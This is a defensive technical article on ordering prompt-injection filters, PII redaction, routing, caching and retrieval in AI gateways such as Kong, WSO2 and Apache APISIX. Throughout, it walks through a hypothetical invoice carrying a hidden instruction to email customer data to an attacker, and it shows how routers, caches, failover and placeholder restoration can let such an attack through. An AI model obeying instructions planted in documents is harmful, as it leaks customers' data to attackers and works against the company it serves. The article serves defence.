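An application can preserve the distinction between the user's text and outside text by marking the outside text before it sends a request. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields, an injection detection service, accepts the user's prompt and any documents in separate fields and returns a separate verdict for each. The accounts application would put the employee's question in one field and the invoice text in the other. If the service flagged the invoice, the application could remove it and tell the employee why, without treating the question as an attack.

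Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several developers, offers input tags for a similar purpose. The application wraps selected parts of a prompt in tags, and Bedrock's guardrail checks the text between them. According to Amazon's documentation, if an application sends the model a single block of text without tags, the prompt-attack filter doesn't run, although the other content filters check the whole prompt. An application that tags only the employee's question would also leave the invoice unchecked. Amazon recommends a new random tag for every request, so that outside text can't imitate it.

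Another option is a gate that checks each tool result as it enters the conversation. Munirathinam includes one among the reusable designs in prompt-shield. Text at that point is known to come from a tool, so the application doesn't have to find it inside a larger prompt. A gate in the application can stop a hostile result before the next request to the model. A gateway can do much the same by checking each tool message separately when that request arrives. Because applications resend earlier messages, the gateway should keep a record of the results it has checked, or it will scan the same ones again on every turn.

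All of these methods require the application to keep outside text separate from the user's question and, ideally, to identify the source of that text. The application must also provide the user's task for the filter to judge whether an instruction belongs in the document. Without the application's help, the gateway can label only material whose source it already knows, such as passages it retrieves itself.

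Labels can still be wrong or too broad. If an employee pastes the invoice's text into the question box, the application will label the hidden instruction as the employee's own words. A document on an internal drive may contain text from an outside contractor, and a customer record may combine reliable account data with comments that anyone could have submitted. If the assistant summarises a hostile document, its summary may repeat the attacker's instruction, and in the next request the application will label that text as the assistant's own earlier reply.

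Correct labels only identify where text came from. In the tests of Prompt Guard 2, the filter received each tool result separately, so outside text was never mixed with the user's question. Even so, many of the attacks on Gemma succeeded. The filter still had to recognise unfamiliar attacks, and it still had no information about what the user wanted.

Applications can also show the labels to the model that answers the question, usually by placing markers around outside text and telling the model not to follow instructions between them. The results vary widely. In INFUSE, this reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 25.7%, but it lowered Gemma-3-12B's utility by 18.3 percentage points. A similar method reduced GPT-4o's attack success rate from 57.7% to 41.7% in tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, but raised Gemma's from 39.5% to 43.9% in tests by Dhouib and colleagues. Markers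 may be worth testing in a particular application, but they don't remove the need for other protection.

Finally, some attacks contain no instruction. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their parser can't detect false data in the expected format. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice, and an attacker has changed the bank account number. The application correctly labels the invoice as outside text, and the filter correctly finds no instruction in it. The assistant sends the money to the wrong account, unless a rule outside the filter requires someone to approve the payment.

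## Should the filter run before or after redaction?

The best order for injection filtering and redaction depends mostly on where the filter runs. A filter on the company's own servers can read the original text before redaction without any data leaving the company. If another company runs the filter, redaction has to come first to keep the customer's data private, but it replaces that data with placeholders, which can hide evidence of an attack.

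Suppose the hidden instruction in the supplier's invoice tells the model to email a summary to an outside address. The invoice then contains two email addresses, the customer's and the attacker's.

### Filter first

If the filter runs before redaction, the detector receives the attacker's full address. Employees often ask assistants to forward a summary, so the address may be the only suspicious part of the injected sentence. A judge model whose prompt lists the company's domains could identify the address as external.

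Kong's Lakera policy runs before the sanitizer, so Lakera, an outside company, receives the customer's address before the sanitizer masks it for the model provider. According to Kong, both inspected requests and responses are available on Lakera's platform. Nearly all of this traffic is harmless, so most of the personal data Lakera receives comes from requests that contain no attack.

This may be acceptable if the company's contract with Lakera covers customer data, but not if the company redacts because customer data must not leave its systems at all. *PII Redaction in an AI Gateway* (Lin, 2026) advises companies to review a remote detection service's region, data retention, access and behaviour during failures before sending it any text. That advice is about services that detect personal data, but it also applies to guardrail services.

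### Redaction first

When redaction comes first, everything after it works with the masked copy. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a design in which the model provider, the application's logs and its trace store (a record of each processing step) all receive the same placeholder text. A guardrail service placed after the redactor would receive that text too.

*PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a system that masks names, addresses and national identity numbers before filtering. Redactors miss some personal data, so the paper's claim that this masking guarantees compliance with the EU's data protection and AI laws in all later processing is too strong. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026), a study of phishing detection, planted made-up personal details in 200 emails and measured how many its redactor removed. It removed only 79.8% of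 names that had no introductory phrase such as "my name is". If a document contained five such names and the misses were independent, the redactor would catch all five only about 32% of the time (0.798^5). Redacting before filtering reduces the personal data an outside filter receives, but some will still get through.

Redaction can also remove information that would help the filter detect an attack. By default, Kong's sanitizer masks every type of data it supports, including email and web addresses, so it hides the attacker's address as well as the customer's. An injected instruction to send a summary to the attacker then reaches the filter with a placeholder for the address, which could stand for a colleague or a stranger.

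Kong's two prompt guards run after the sanitizer, so they have this problem. If the security team adds a known hostile domain to the pattern guard's deny list, the pattern won't match once the sanitizer has masked the address. Kong also offers a synthetic mode, which replaces each value with an invented one of the same type, such as "Amir" for "John". The text reads more naturally, but the filter would check an invented address instead of the one in the invoice.

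Sometimes masking defeats the attack by itself. In its permanent mode, WSO2's redaction policy replaces each match with five asterisks, so a model that obeyed an injected instruction to send a summary to an attacker's address would have no address to use. This works only if the redactor recognises the address, and some attacks don't need one. An instruction to approve an invoice, for example, would pass through redaction unchanged.

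Masking also limits what a successful attack can reveal, because the model can't leak data it never received. *SD-RAG* (2026) defends against hostile questions by redacting retrieved passages before a model answers from them. *SD-RAG* assumes the passages themselves are harmless, which isn't true of the invoice. A redactor that only matches patterns would still remove the customer's address, because it doesn't follow instructions.

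### No direct measurement of the effect on detection

No published study appears to have tested an injection filter on the same attacks with and without redaction. Redaction might lower the filter's score by removing a suspicious address, or raise it by inserting placeholders that the classifier treats as unusual.

Hakim and colleagues come fairly close to measuring how redaction affects detection. In a review of 28 redacted emails, 23% of the 155 placeholders hid a harmless word, but the reviewer judged that none of these made the email harder to assess. However, the reviewer was a person looking for phishing, and the redactor deliberately kept web domains. They also gave every detector in their main comparison the same redacted text, so we don't know how the detectors would have done on the original emails.

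A company could answer this question for its own filter by running a set of test attacks and harmless documents through it twice, once before redaction and once after. *Redakto* (2026) used a similar design. It trained classifiers on original medical and legal texts, then tested them on redacted versions, comparing typed labels such as PERSON with random strings and rows of X's as replacements for the redacted text.

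Until someone does this, detection rates measured on original text are an unreliable guide to how well a filter works on text with placeholders. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which studies combinations of jailbreak defences, similarly argues that putting the same components in a different order creates a different system, and that results from one don't carry over to the other.

### Patterns, entity recognisers and language models

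Redactors find personal data in three main ways. Some redactors are safer than others to run on text that no filter has checked, so the choice of redactor affects whether the filter should run first.

Pattern-based redactors search for data with a fixed form and don't follow instructions in the text. In the test by Hakim and colleagues, patterns removed every planted email address, phone number, payment card number and US social security number. But the version used in their experiments had no pattern for IP addresses and missed all of them, along with every date written with the day first. WSO2's *PII Redaction for LLMs* (2026) notes that the gateway's built-in phone pattern matches only North American numbers. In its demonstration, the name "Alex Carter" passes through unchanged because the policy doesn't look for names.

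An entity recogniser is a trained model that labels parts of a text, such as names, places and organisations. Microsoft's open-source Presidio, which several gateways use, combines such a model with patterns. According to Traefik, Presidio adds a delay of about 200 milliseconds. Recognisers can find names, which have no fixed form, but less reliably than patterns find card numbers. *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models* (2025) reports that Presidio missed items and applied many wrong labels. In the test by Hakim and colleagues, when names appeared without an introductory phrase, the share removed ranged from 57% for African first names to 96% for Arabic ones, although each group had only 20 to 45 names. The application can sometimes give the redactor a specific name to search for, because, as *Redacting Personal Data* points out, a service's own records often show whose data it is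 handling.

Like an injection classifier, a recogniser outputs only labels. An attacker might get a value past it, but can't make it rewrite the request.

API7's rewriting policy uses a language model as the redactor. It sends the whole request to the model with a prompt to return it as JSON, with personal data replaced and everything else preserved. The gateway then replaces the request body with the model's output. If the model followed an instruction hidden in the invoice, it could leave the customer's address unmasked, change the employee's question or delete the sentence that the prompt guard would have caught. Every later policy would then read the altered request, whereas an attack on a judge model can only produce a wrong verdict.

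The prompt guard can't prevent this, because it runs after the rewriting model. API7 recommends a trusted or self-hosted rewriting model if the original content can't leave the company, but its sample configuration uses OpenAI's GPT-4o both to mask the request and to answer it. With those settings, OpenAI receives the personal data in the first call, so masking it in the second doesn't keep it from OpenAI.

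The extra risk doesn't clearly improve redaction. *RedactionBench* (2026) found that smaller specialised recognisers outperformed small language models trained for the task. If a company wants a language model's judgement, *LLM-Redactor* (2026) describes a safer arrangement. Patterns and Presidio find the data to replace, and a local language model only answers questions about whether the text is sensitive. A strict mode refuses the request when confidence in a detection is low.

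### What the response check reads

In reversible redaction, the gateway has to keep the values it replaces. In WSO2's *PII Masking Regex Guardrail*, the policy replaces the first email address with `[EMAIL_0000]` and the second with `[EMAIL_0001]`, and stores the original values in the request's metadata. When the model's answer arrives, the policy searches for those exact placeholders and puts the original values back.

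WSO2's gateway runs response policies in reverse order, so the position of the filter also determines what it reads on the way back.

| | Filter, then redaction | Redaction, then filter |
|---|---|---|
| Request check reads | Real addresses | Placeholders |
| Model provider receives | Placeholders | Placeholders |
| Response check reads | Restored addresses | Placeholders |
| An outside filter receives the customer's address | Yes, and again if the answer repeats it | Only if the redactor misses it |

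In the first arrangement, the redaction step restores the original values before the filter checks the response, so the filter can detect the attacker's domain or a particular customer's details. If the filter is an outside service, it may receive those details a second time.

In the second arrangement, the filter checks the response while it still contains placeholders, and the redaction policy restores the values afterwards. The filter can't identify whose address a placeholder represents, but the placeholder clearly marks personal data, so a simple local rule could block any answer with a placeholder inside a web link. After restoration, the rule would have to recognise every kind of name and number that might appear in the link.

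Neither order catches personal data that the redactor never masked. In a live test, WSO2 asked a model to write a support ticket with an invented email address, and the address came back unmasked because the policy only restores its own placeholders. Catching new personal data requires a separate scan of the response, preferably before restoration, because a later scan would also flag the values that the gateway had just restored. Kong's sanitizer, when set to cover both directions, scans the response before restoring the request's values.

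The order on responses can vary by gateway. Agentgateway runs its response guards in the same order as its request guards, according to its *Content safety and PII protection*. Kong's documentation for Lakera Guard and the sanitizer doesn't specify which acts first on a response. An administrator can find out by sending a made-up name through both and checking which version the filter received.

Restoration can also go wrong without an attacker. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for such tools, separately counts placeholders that the model invents and those that the tool issued. An invented placeholder usually has no stored value, so the user would see the placeholder itself. In 2025, Kong fixed a bug that affected responses when replacement texts of different lengths began the same way, as PLACEHOLDER1 and PLACEHOLDER10 do.

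### Restored values in links and tool calls

Reversible redaction can undo its own protection when the model's output triggers an action. Suppose the filter misses the hidden instruction and the model obeys it:

1. The redaction policy replaces the customer's address with EMAIL_0000 and the attacker's with EMAIL_0001.
2. The model calls the email tool with EMAIL_0001 as the recipient and a summary that mentions EMAIL_0000.
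3. If the gateway restores placeholders throughout the response, including tool calls, it replaces both with the real addresses.
4. The application sends the customer's address to the attacker.

Redaction worked as intended, because the model provider never received either address. But it did not protect against the attacker, because the gateway restored the masked data at the last step. Masking the destination stops this attack only if nothing restores it later.

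A link in the answer carries the same risk. If the model puts a customer's redacted details in a web address and the gateway restores them, the site's owner receives them when the employee clicks the link. Some applications load images automatically, so an image's address can send the details without a click.

Refusing to restore any values in tool calls would be safe but would break ordinary work. An employee who asks the assistant to email a customer needs the real address in the recipient field. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) finds that the timing of restoration determines which components can read the original values, and refers to an "authorized boundary" that those values should not cross early. For the accounts assistant, that boundary could be the email tool. The gateway would restore values in the text shown to the employee but leave placeholders in tool calls. The application would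 fill in the real values only after checking that the tool and the recipient were permitted. The gateway would therefore have to share its stored values with the application, which ordinary restoration at the gateway doesn't do.

In a redaction-first chain, the response check approves a tool call addressed to a placeholder such as EMAIL_0001, and the gateway then fills in the attacker's address. In a filter-first chain, the check at least reads the real recipient. Any chain that restores values after its last check needs another check on the final destination.

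Restoration also affects the next turn of the conversation. The application sends the restored values back as part of the history, along with the original invoice, so the gateway has to mask the whole conversation every time. *SurrogateShield* (2026) warns that systems that clean only the current turn resend earlier personal data with every follow-up. The setup form in WSO2's tutorial applies redaction only to the last message by default. If the employee pastes in the invoice and then asks a second question, the provider receives the invoice unmasked with the second request. Kong's notes for version 3.14 also describe a change from sanitizing the entire request body to sanitizing only the latest message, so a company on that version should test a conversation of several turns.

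### Ways to combine the two orders

One compromise is to run a local filter on the original text, redact it, and then send the masked text to an outside filter. The local filter can check the full text, and the outside filter provides a second check without receiving most of the personal data. Traefik recommends roughly this order. Its patterns block obvious injections and mask card numbers, then Presidio looks for other personal data, and larger models check what remains.

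Traefik's sample rules search every chat message for injections, but they mask card numbers only in fields with names such as "customer.payment". They would leave a card number in the invoice text unmasked, because the invoice is part of a chat message.

A local filter can still be effective. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues described earlier, PIGuard, which a company can run itself, caught almost as many injections as Lakera Guard and flagged far fewer harmless texts. If a local filter does about as well on the company's own traffic, the outside service may not be worth the exposure.

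Another option is to redact selectively before sending text to an outside filter. Hakim and colleagues run their fixed rules on the raw email inside the organisation and send only redacted text to outside services. Their redactor hides the part of an email address before the @ sign but keeps the domain. It also keeps the main part of each web address but drops the query string, which often contains personal details. In the invoice, this would hide the customer's name but leave the attacker's domain visible to the filter. Some personal data would remain, because a domain can identify a small business or a person with their own website. A redactor could hide domains too and still keep the most useful distinction by labelling each address as the company's own or external.

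Masking less can also improve the answers. *PII-Bench* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 200 descriptions of people. With all personal data masked, the answers scored 0.52 for usefulness. Masking only the data unrelated to the user's question raised the score to 0.89 but reduced the share of personal data protected from 100% to 83%. It also requires the redactor to work out which data is relevant to the question, which is harder than finding email addresses.

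The gateway could also send the original text to the filter and the redactor at the same time. If the filter finds nothing, the gateway forwards only the redacted copy. The filter can then check the full text, and the model provider receives none of the masked data. The main advantage over running the filter first is speed, since the request waits only for the slower of the two. Traefik's parallel guards can't do this because they forward the original text. Running the filter and redactor in parallel protects the customer's data only if the filter is local. An outside filter would receive the unredacted text, just as it does when the filter runs first.

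For some tasks, the company can avoid sending the document. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a system for checking customers' identities in regulated finance. Software inside the permitted region extracts only the fields that the check requires, and a redaction proxy masks those fields before anything goes to the outside model. The model never receives free-form text from the document, so an attacker has much less room to insert an instruction, although the paper doesn't claim that this eliminates the risk. A payment assistant could handle an invoice's amount, due date and reference number this way. The approach wouldn't help an employee who wants a summary of a long contract.

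The best default for the accounts assistant is to run a local filter on the original text and then redact it. If the company also wants an outside filter, that filter should run after a redactor that preserves domains.

### What the log keeps after a block

If the filter runs first and rejects the invoice, the gateway hasn't yet redacted it, so any text it logs is the original, including the customer's address. Kong's Lakera policy leaves this text out of the log by default but still records the type of detector, which message triggered it and an identifier for the caller. That is often enough to count attacks and find the affected application. Lakera's platform may still hold the full text even if the company's own log doesn't.

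When redaction runs first, the log can safely keep more of the blocked request. But redaction also replaces the attacker's address with a placeholder, and investigators need that address to search for other victims. They may not be able to recover the address later. WSO2 keeps the original values only temporarily, and *LLM-Redactor* discards them after restoration.

The redactor can create a sensitive log of its own. Kong's sanitizer can record the items it removes, and Kong's *Use AI PII Sanitizer plugin to protect sensitive data in responses* shows how to write that record to a file for auditing. Since version 3.13, administrators have been able to turn off this recording because the items may be sensitive. MuleSoft's gateway lets administrators log either its findings or a masked version of them. AISIX, the gateway that Lin describes, records only the names of the detectors that matched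 and the number of matches.

A redaction policy can also hide an attack from the security team by blocking the request. Kong's sanitizer has a "block_if_detected" setting that rejects any request with personal data and returns the types and number of items it found. If the company uses a prompt guard that runs after the sanitizer, the guard never checks a rejected request. The logs would then record the invoice as an employee's privacy violation, with no sign that a supplier's document contained an attack.

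A company can keep useful evidence without copying every blocked document into its general log. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends checking where documents came from and comparing hashes (short codes computed from a text) to detect unexpected changes. If the gateway recorded the hash and source of each blocked passage, investigators could find the same invoice in the company's files without having any of its text in the log. The full original could go to a separate store that only the security team can open, with a fixed deletion date.

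## Where should the filter stand relative to routing, caching and added text?

The injection filter usually belongs before routing and before the cache lookup, where it checks every request and a rejected request uses little compute. One filter there isn't always enough, because some destinations need stricter settings than others and a gateway may add passages from documents after the filter has run.

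### How a gateway chooses a model

With a fixed rule, the gateway looks up the destination. On Kong, an application can put an alias in the request's model field, and the gateway sends the request to the model the administrator assigned to that alias.

When a gateway routes by cost or load, any of several models can answer a given request. Kong can send requests to the models in turn, or to the one with the lowest latency or the lowest recent usage. Since version 3.10, it can also measure usage by cost.

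A gateway that routes by content examines the prompt itself. Kong's version, called semantic routing, converts the prompt into a vector, compares that with a description of each model and picks the closest match. An administrator might use it to send simple questions to a cheap model and questions about contracts to an expensive one, with a catch-all model for prompts that fit neither description.

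### Filtering before routing

A filter that runs before routing applies the same settings whichever model will answer. When it rejects a request, the company doesn't pay for a model call, or for the routing decision if the gateway routes by content.

However, the filter may lack information about where the request is going, or which tools a hidden instruction could trigger there. The request body usually names the requested model and lists the application's tools, so a filter could use this information. But the name may be an alias for several models, and some of them may have tools that run inside the provider's service and don't appear in the request.

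A filter with one setting for every destination is too strict for some or too lenient for others. Suppose a gateway handles 100,000 harmless requests a day, and 10,000 of them go to a model that can send email. A strict setting wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, and a lenient one blocks 0.2%. Using the strict setting for everything blocks 2,000 harmless requests a day. Using the strict setting only for the model that can send email, and the lenient one for everything else, blocks 380 (200 and 180 respectively).

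### Filtering after routing

A filter that runs after routing can have different settings for each destination. In WSO2's gateway, this means attaching it to the provider chain, which runs after the application's proxy chain.

The filter can be attached to a proxy or to a provider, and each choice leaves a gap. A filter on the accounts assistant's proxy covers that assistant whichever provider answers, but another team could create a second proxy without the filter and reach the same models unchecked. Attaching the filter to a provider covers every proxy that uses that provider, but not requests to a provider that someone later adds for a trial. A company that launches applications every week and changes providers once a year is more likely to forget the filter on a new proxy than on a new provider.

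Whether a filter works can also depend on how an administrator has configured the route. On Apache APISIX, for example, the Lakera policy can't inspect requests on a route that lacks the gateway's AI proxy policy. It fails open by default, so it lets those requests through.

A company can reasonably put a general filter in every proxy chain and a stricter one in the provider chain of any model with powerful tools. Requests to those models then go through two checks, which adds delay and a second chance of a false alarm. To find routes without a filter, the company can send the made-up test word described earlier through every combination of proxy and provider.

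### Content-based routers read untrusted text

A router that chooses a model based on the request's content processes the same hostile text as the filter. If it reads the whole request, whoever wrote a document in that request can influence which model answers.

In a simplified example, an administrator describes one model as suitable for finance, with the vector (1, 0), and another as suitable for casual conversation, with the vector (0, 1). The employee's question and a normal invoice together produce the vector (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity is 0.8 to the finance description and 0.6 to the conversation description, so the finance model gets the request. If the supplier adds several paragraphs of small talk to the invoice, the vector might become (0.6, 0.8). The conversation model then gets the request, although the employee's question hasn't changed.

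An injection filter is unlikely to flag those paragraphs, because small talk contains no instruction. Yet they could cause the router to send the request to a model that follows hidden instructions more readily, where a separate instruction in the same invoice would be more likely to work. The router could also send the request to the most expensive model, raising the company's bill, or to a provider that shouldn't receive financial data.

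Some routers use a language model to choose which model handles a request, so an attacker could try to give the router instructions. As with a judge model, restricting the output limits the damage. If the router can only return a name from a list, a successful attacker can make it choose the wrong model but can't make it rewrite the request.

The company can reduce the risk by routing on the employee's question alone, without tool results or attached documents, if the application keeps them separate. It can also use fixed rules for decisions that affect security. For example, the accounts assistant's credential could determine which regions, providers and tools are allowed, and the content-based router would then choose only among models that meet those conditions. An attacker who fooled the router could make the company pay more or get a worse summary, but couldn't send the data to a forbidden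 provider.

Routing may also involve another service. Kong lists a policy that lets NVIDIA's Switchyard Decision API choose the model. If a policy like this sends the prompt outside the company, the gateway should filter and redact the prompt first.

### A router with its own safety checks

*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) presents a design that combines routing with safety checks. The router works in three layers:

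1. It extracts signals from the request. There are thirteen types, including keyword patterns, similarity to examples, the subject and the language.
2. It combines the signals with Boolean rules, which join conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A rule might select one decision if the subject is finance and the language is English.
3. It runs the chain of plugins attached to that decision. These can perform safety checks, look for a cached answer or add text to the prompt.

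The plugin chain depends on the decision, so an administrator can use a strict injection check for finance requests and a lighter one for translation. Filtering after routing has the same advantage, but the weakness is more serious here because hostile text that changes a signal can change both the model and the safety checks. A finance request that the router mistakes for a translation request gets the lighter check, and a request matched to a decision without a safety plugin gets no check.

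A safety classifier's result can also help determine the routing decision. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026), a later paper from the same project, describes a two-stage design that adds little delay to harmless traffic and applies a separate policy to each category of risk. The router can block a prompt that violates privacy, send one that invites misinformation to a model with better factual grounding, or log a request for specialised advice. An injection check used in this way runs before the router chooses a model, so it still runs if the prompt's subject is misclassified.

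Several signals can apply to one request. A question about fraud might count as both finance and security, and the matching rules might select different decisions. The project has a method for detecting such conflicts, but an administrator still has to decide which rule takes priority. The rule with the stricter checks is the safer choice.

The project also aims to run the router without its own graphics processor, since that processor could be used to answer requests instead. This favours small, fast classifiers, which the earlier tests showed can work well on familiar attacks but badly on unfamiliar ones.

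According to *vLLM Semantic Router*, AI coding agents can write routing policies from plain-language descriptions. A policy that sends every request to a sensible model could still omit the injection check from one rule, so a company that uses such policies should test each rule's safety as well as its choice of model. One injection filter in front of the whole router would cover such omissions, although the router's own checks could still add protection for particular subjects.

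### Retries and failover

When a model call fails, the gateway may retry it or send the request to a backup provider (failover). *AI Gateway Reloaded* (Suchier, 2026), a consultant's overview of Kong's recent versions, describes retry policies, failure thresholds and automatic rerouting away from unhealthy providers. Administrators can also specify which failures make Kong switch to the next model.

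If the application resends a request, the filter checks it again because the request passes through the whole chain. If the gateway retries internally, it probably keeps the filter's first verdict. Kong runs each configured instance of a policy once per request, which implies that a guard doesn't check the prompt again before failover, although Kong's description of the rule doesn't cover retries.

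Running the same classifier twice on the same text would add nothing. What changes at failover is everything after the filter:

- **The message format.** The gateway may have to convert the request to the backup's format, and a filter in the backup's provider chain then needs an extractor for that format. Until version 3.10, a fault stopped Kong from failing over between providers with different formats at all.
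- **The gateway's own checks.** If an administrator attached the strict filter only to the main provider, requests to the backup get just the general one.
- **The provider's safeguards.** The main provider may run its own injection check, and the backup may not. The backup model may also follow hidden instructions more often.

Failover can undo a block. Suppose the main provider detects the hidden instruction in the invoice and returns an error. If the gateway treats that error as an outage, it sends the invoice to the backup, which may not check for hidden instructions. Administrators should therefore exclude the provider's safety rejections from the errors that trigger failover. This can be difficult if the provider uses the same error code for a rejected prompt and a malformed request.

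Retrying after a poor answer raises a similar problem. Suchier describes a Kong policy in which a second language model scores each answer from 1 to 100. If the score is low, the gateway can request a new answer or send the prompt to another model. If an injection spoiled the first answer, the new request still contains the injection. After a low score, the gateway should check the input again, or at least record the score and the retry together.

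The simplest protection against these gaps is to run the filter before the gateway chooses between the main provider and the backup. The company should also test the backup with the same attacks and tools as the main provider, because the backup might receive real traffic only during an outage.

### What a cache hit skips

When a request arrives, a cache checks for a stored answer. If it finds one, called a hit, the gateway skips the model call and any policies between the cache and the model. Otherwise, the cache stores the model's answer.

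Kong gives its semantic cache a priority of 765. The guards discussed earlier all have higher numbers, so they check a request before the gateway looks for a cached answer. Kong doesn't specify in its description of the cache whether response guards check cached answers. An administrator can test this by adding a word from a cached answer to the response guard's deny list and asking the same question again.

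If 30% of requests are cache hits, putting the filter after the lookup would give it 30% fewer requests to check. An injection in one of those requests still wouldn't reach the model, because the gateway doesn't call the model on a hit. But the security team would lose its record of those attempts, and the cache would process unchecked text.

To find similar cached questions, the gateway first sends text to an embedding model, which another company may run. The example configuration in Apache APISIX's *ai-cache* uses an OpenAI model. If the question contains a customer's name, the embedding provider receives the name unless it has already been redacted.

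Redacting before the cache lookup creates a different problem, because it can make two different requests look identical. Suppose one employee asks how much Ana Ruiz owes and another asks how much Ben Cole owes. After redaction, both questions may contain the same placeholder. The cache would then return the answer about Ana Ruiz to the second employee, and the gateway could restore the placeholder as Ben Cole. The second employee would see Ana Ruiz's debt under Ben Cole's name. Requests with redacted values should therefore bypass the cache, unless the cache can distinguish the original values without exposing them.

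### When the cache stores a poisoned answer

A successful injection affects the request that contained it. A gateway with a cache may also store the resulting answer and give it to other people, which is a form of cache poisoning.

The risk depends on what the cache compares. Apache APISIX has an exact cache, which requires the whole prompt to match, and an optional semantic cache. By default, the semantic cache converts only the latest user message into a vector and ignores system messages, assistant messages and tool results. Suppose an employee asks the accounts assistant to summarise an invoice, and the file reader returns the text as a tool result. A colleague then asks the same question about a different invoice. The exact cache finds no match because the invoices differ, but the semantic cache can match the two requests because the questions have the same vector. The colleague could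 then receive a summary of the first invoice, including anything an instruction hidden in that invoice made the model write.

The error would occur without an attack, but an attack makes it more harmful. A semantic cache entry lasts 24 hours by default. If 50 employees asked the same question in that time and only one had opened a hostile invoice, the invoice could affect all 50 answers.

Raising the similarity threshold wouldn't help, because identical questions have a similarity of 1 and the threshold matters only for paraphrases. In one Apache APISIX example, two ways of asking what the product is have a similarity of 0.9487. They match at the example's threshold of 0.92 but wouldn't at the default of 0.95.

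The administrator can include tool results in the comparison, but this makes cache hits rarer. In the chat format described in Traefik's *Semantic Cache*, tool messages are included unless the administrator excludes them. Kong added an option to exclude them in version 3.9. An administrator might turn it on to save money without realising that the cache would no longer distinguish between questions about different documents.

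Giving each caller a separate cache limits how far a poisoned answer can spread. On Apache APISIX, everyone who uses a route shares its cache by default, and the documentation warns that one customer could receive another's answer. Traefik keeps a separate cache for each caller by default and bypasses the cache if it can't identify the caller. But the caller may be an application, so if the whole accounts department uses an assistant with one credential, everyone in the department shares a cache.

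Expiry limits how long the answer remains available. By default, Apache APISIX keeps exact matches for an hour, and Traefik keeps entries in its databases forever. Updating the filter doesn't remove answers the gateway has already stored, so an administrator should clear the affected part of the cache after finding a successful attack.

For high-risk uses, Traefik offers a read-only mode. An internal route fills the cache with approved answers, and the public route can retrieve them but can't add new ones. This suits a help desk with a few hundred common questions, but it wouldn't help the accounts assistant, which receives new invoices every day.

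A response check should run before the gateway stores an answer. Apache APISIX stores a streamed answer only once the stream is complete. If the check inspects a stream in pieces, the gateway should likewise store nothing until the last piece has passed. The check may still miss a false but ordinary-looking summary, so the safest rule is to store only answers to questions without tool results or retrieved passages. On Apache APISIX, an application can add a header to requests that contain documents, and the administrator can make the cache ignore requests with that header.

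A filter's refusals can also end up in the cache. Traefik's cache stores any response with status code 200, and one of Traefik's guard examples returns that code when it blocks a request. If the cache is in front of such a guard, it could store the refusal and return it to someone who asks a similar but harmless question. Returning an error code for blocked requests prevents this.

### Text that the gateway adds

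Some policies add text to the prompt or rewrite it. If they run after the filter, the model receives text that the filter never checked. How much this matters depends on who wrote the text.

A prompt decorator adds fixed messages, such as the company's safety rules, before or after the conversation. The administrator wrote these messages, so they are unlikely to contain an attack. Checking them could also set off a false alarm on every request, for example if one tells the model to refuse attempts to override its rules.

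A prompt template combines the administrator's trusted wording with untrusted values from the user. If the filter runs before the gateway fills in the template, those values may still be in separate fields that the filter doesn't read. It's better to run the filter after the template is filled in, or to configure it to read those fields.

A prompt compressor shortens the text to save tokens. Suchier describes Kong's compressor as preserving the prompt's meaning, which would include the meaning of a hidden instruction. Compression might make an attack harder to detect by removing a word that a pattern needs, or easier to detect by removing the harmless words around the instruction. A filter before the compressor checks the original wording but not the version that the model receives. For an important application, the company should test its attacks in both original and compressed form.

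Passages that the gateway retrieves are the greatest risk, because outsiders may have written them. Kong, for example, says its retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) injector converts the prompt into a vector, searches a database for the most similar passages and adds them to the request.

The injector has a priority of 778, so policies with higher numbers run before it. Kong's *AI Custom Guardrail*, *AI GCP Model Armor* and *AI AWS Guardrails* each describe a policy that runs before the injector and sends text to a guardrail service. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard* describes one that runs after it. The table compares these and several other policies in the general-purpose Kong Gateway.

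| Priority | Policy | Runs after the gateway adds retrieved passages? |
|---|---|---|
| 785 | AI Custom Guardrail | No |
| 784 | AI Lakera Guard | No |
| 783 | AI GCP Model Armor | No |
| 781 | AI AWS Guardrails | No |
| 778 | AI RAG Injector | Adds the passages |
| 776 | AI PII Sanitizer | Yes |
| 775 | AI Semantic Prompt Guard | Yes |
| 774 | AI Azure Content Safety | Yes |
| 773 | AI Prompt Template | Yes |
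| 772 | AI Prompt Decorator | Yes |
| 771 | AI Prompt Guard | Yes |

Lakera Guard and the three other policies that run before the injector check the employee's question but not the passages the injector adds. Lakera's check happens before Kong sends anything to the model, but the gateway can still add text in between.

The sanitizer runs after the injector, so it can redact personal data in the passages the injector adds. The two prompt guards can also check these passages, but the pattern-based guard reads only user messages by default, so it ignores any passages added to a system message.

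Administrators set the role for retrieved text with "inject_as_role". Kong warns that the system role gives the model stronger guidance but carries a higher risk of prompt injection, and recommends the user role for untrusted content. The prompt guard's default scope is another reason to choose the user role. But the passages then have the same label as the employee's question, so a filter that reads the finished request may not be able to tell them apart.

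In the general-purpose Kong Gateway, an administrator can clone the Lakera policy and give the clone a priority below 776. The original would check the application's request, and the clone would check the retrieved passages after the sanitizer had redacted them. This would double the calls to Lakera, and the company would have to accept that the original check receives unredacted text. The administrator could instead use only the later check, but the embedding model would then process unfiltered prompts.

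AI Gateway 2.0 fixes the priorities of built-in policies. Kong's *AI RAG Injector Policy*, which covers that version, gives the same advice about roles but doesn't list the injector's priority. A company using the injector can find out the order by putting the made-up test word in a stored document and asking a question that retrieves it.

### Checking documents before the gateway retrieves them

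Because the gateway can identify the source of each passage it retrieves, it could send each one to the filter separately, with a label and perhaps the employee's question, before adding it to the prompt.

The company can also check documents when it adds them to the database. If employees' questions retrieve the same passage 1,000 times, this requires one check instead of 1,000. Kong suggests passages of 200 to 1,000 tokens, so a classifier with a limit of 512 tokens could check the shorter ones whole and would need to split the rest. A check at this stage can't judge whether an instruction fits the employees' task, because nobody knows yet what they will ask. The company would also need to check old documents again after updating the filter.

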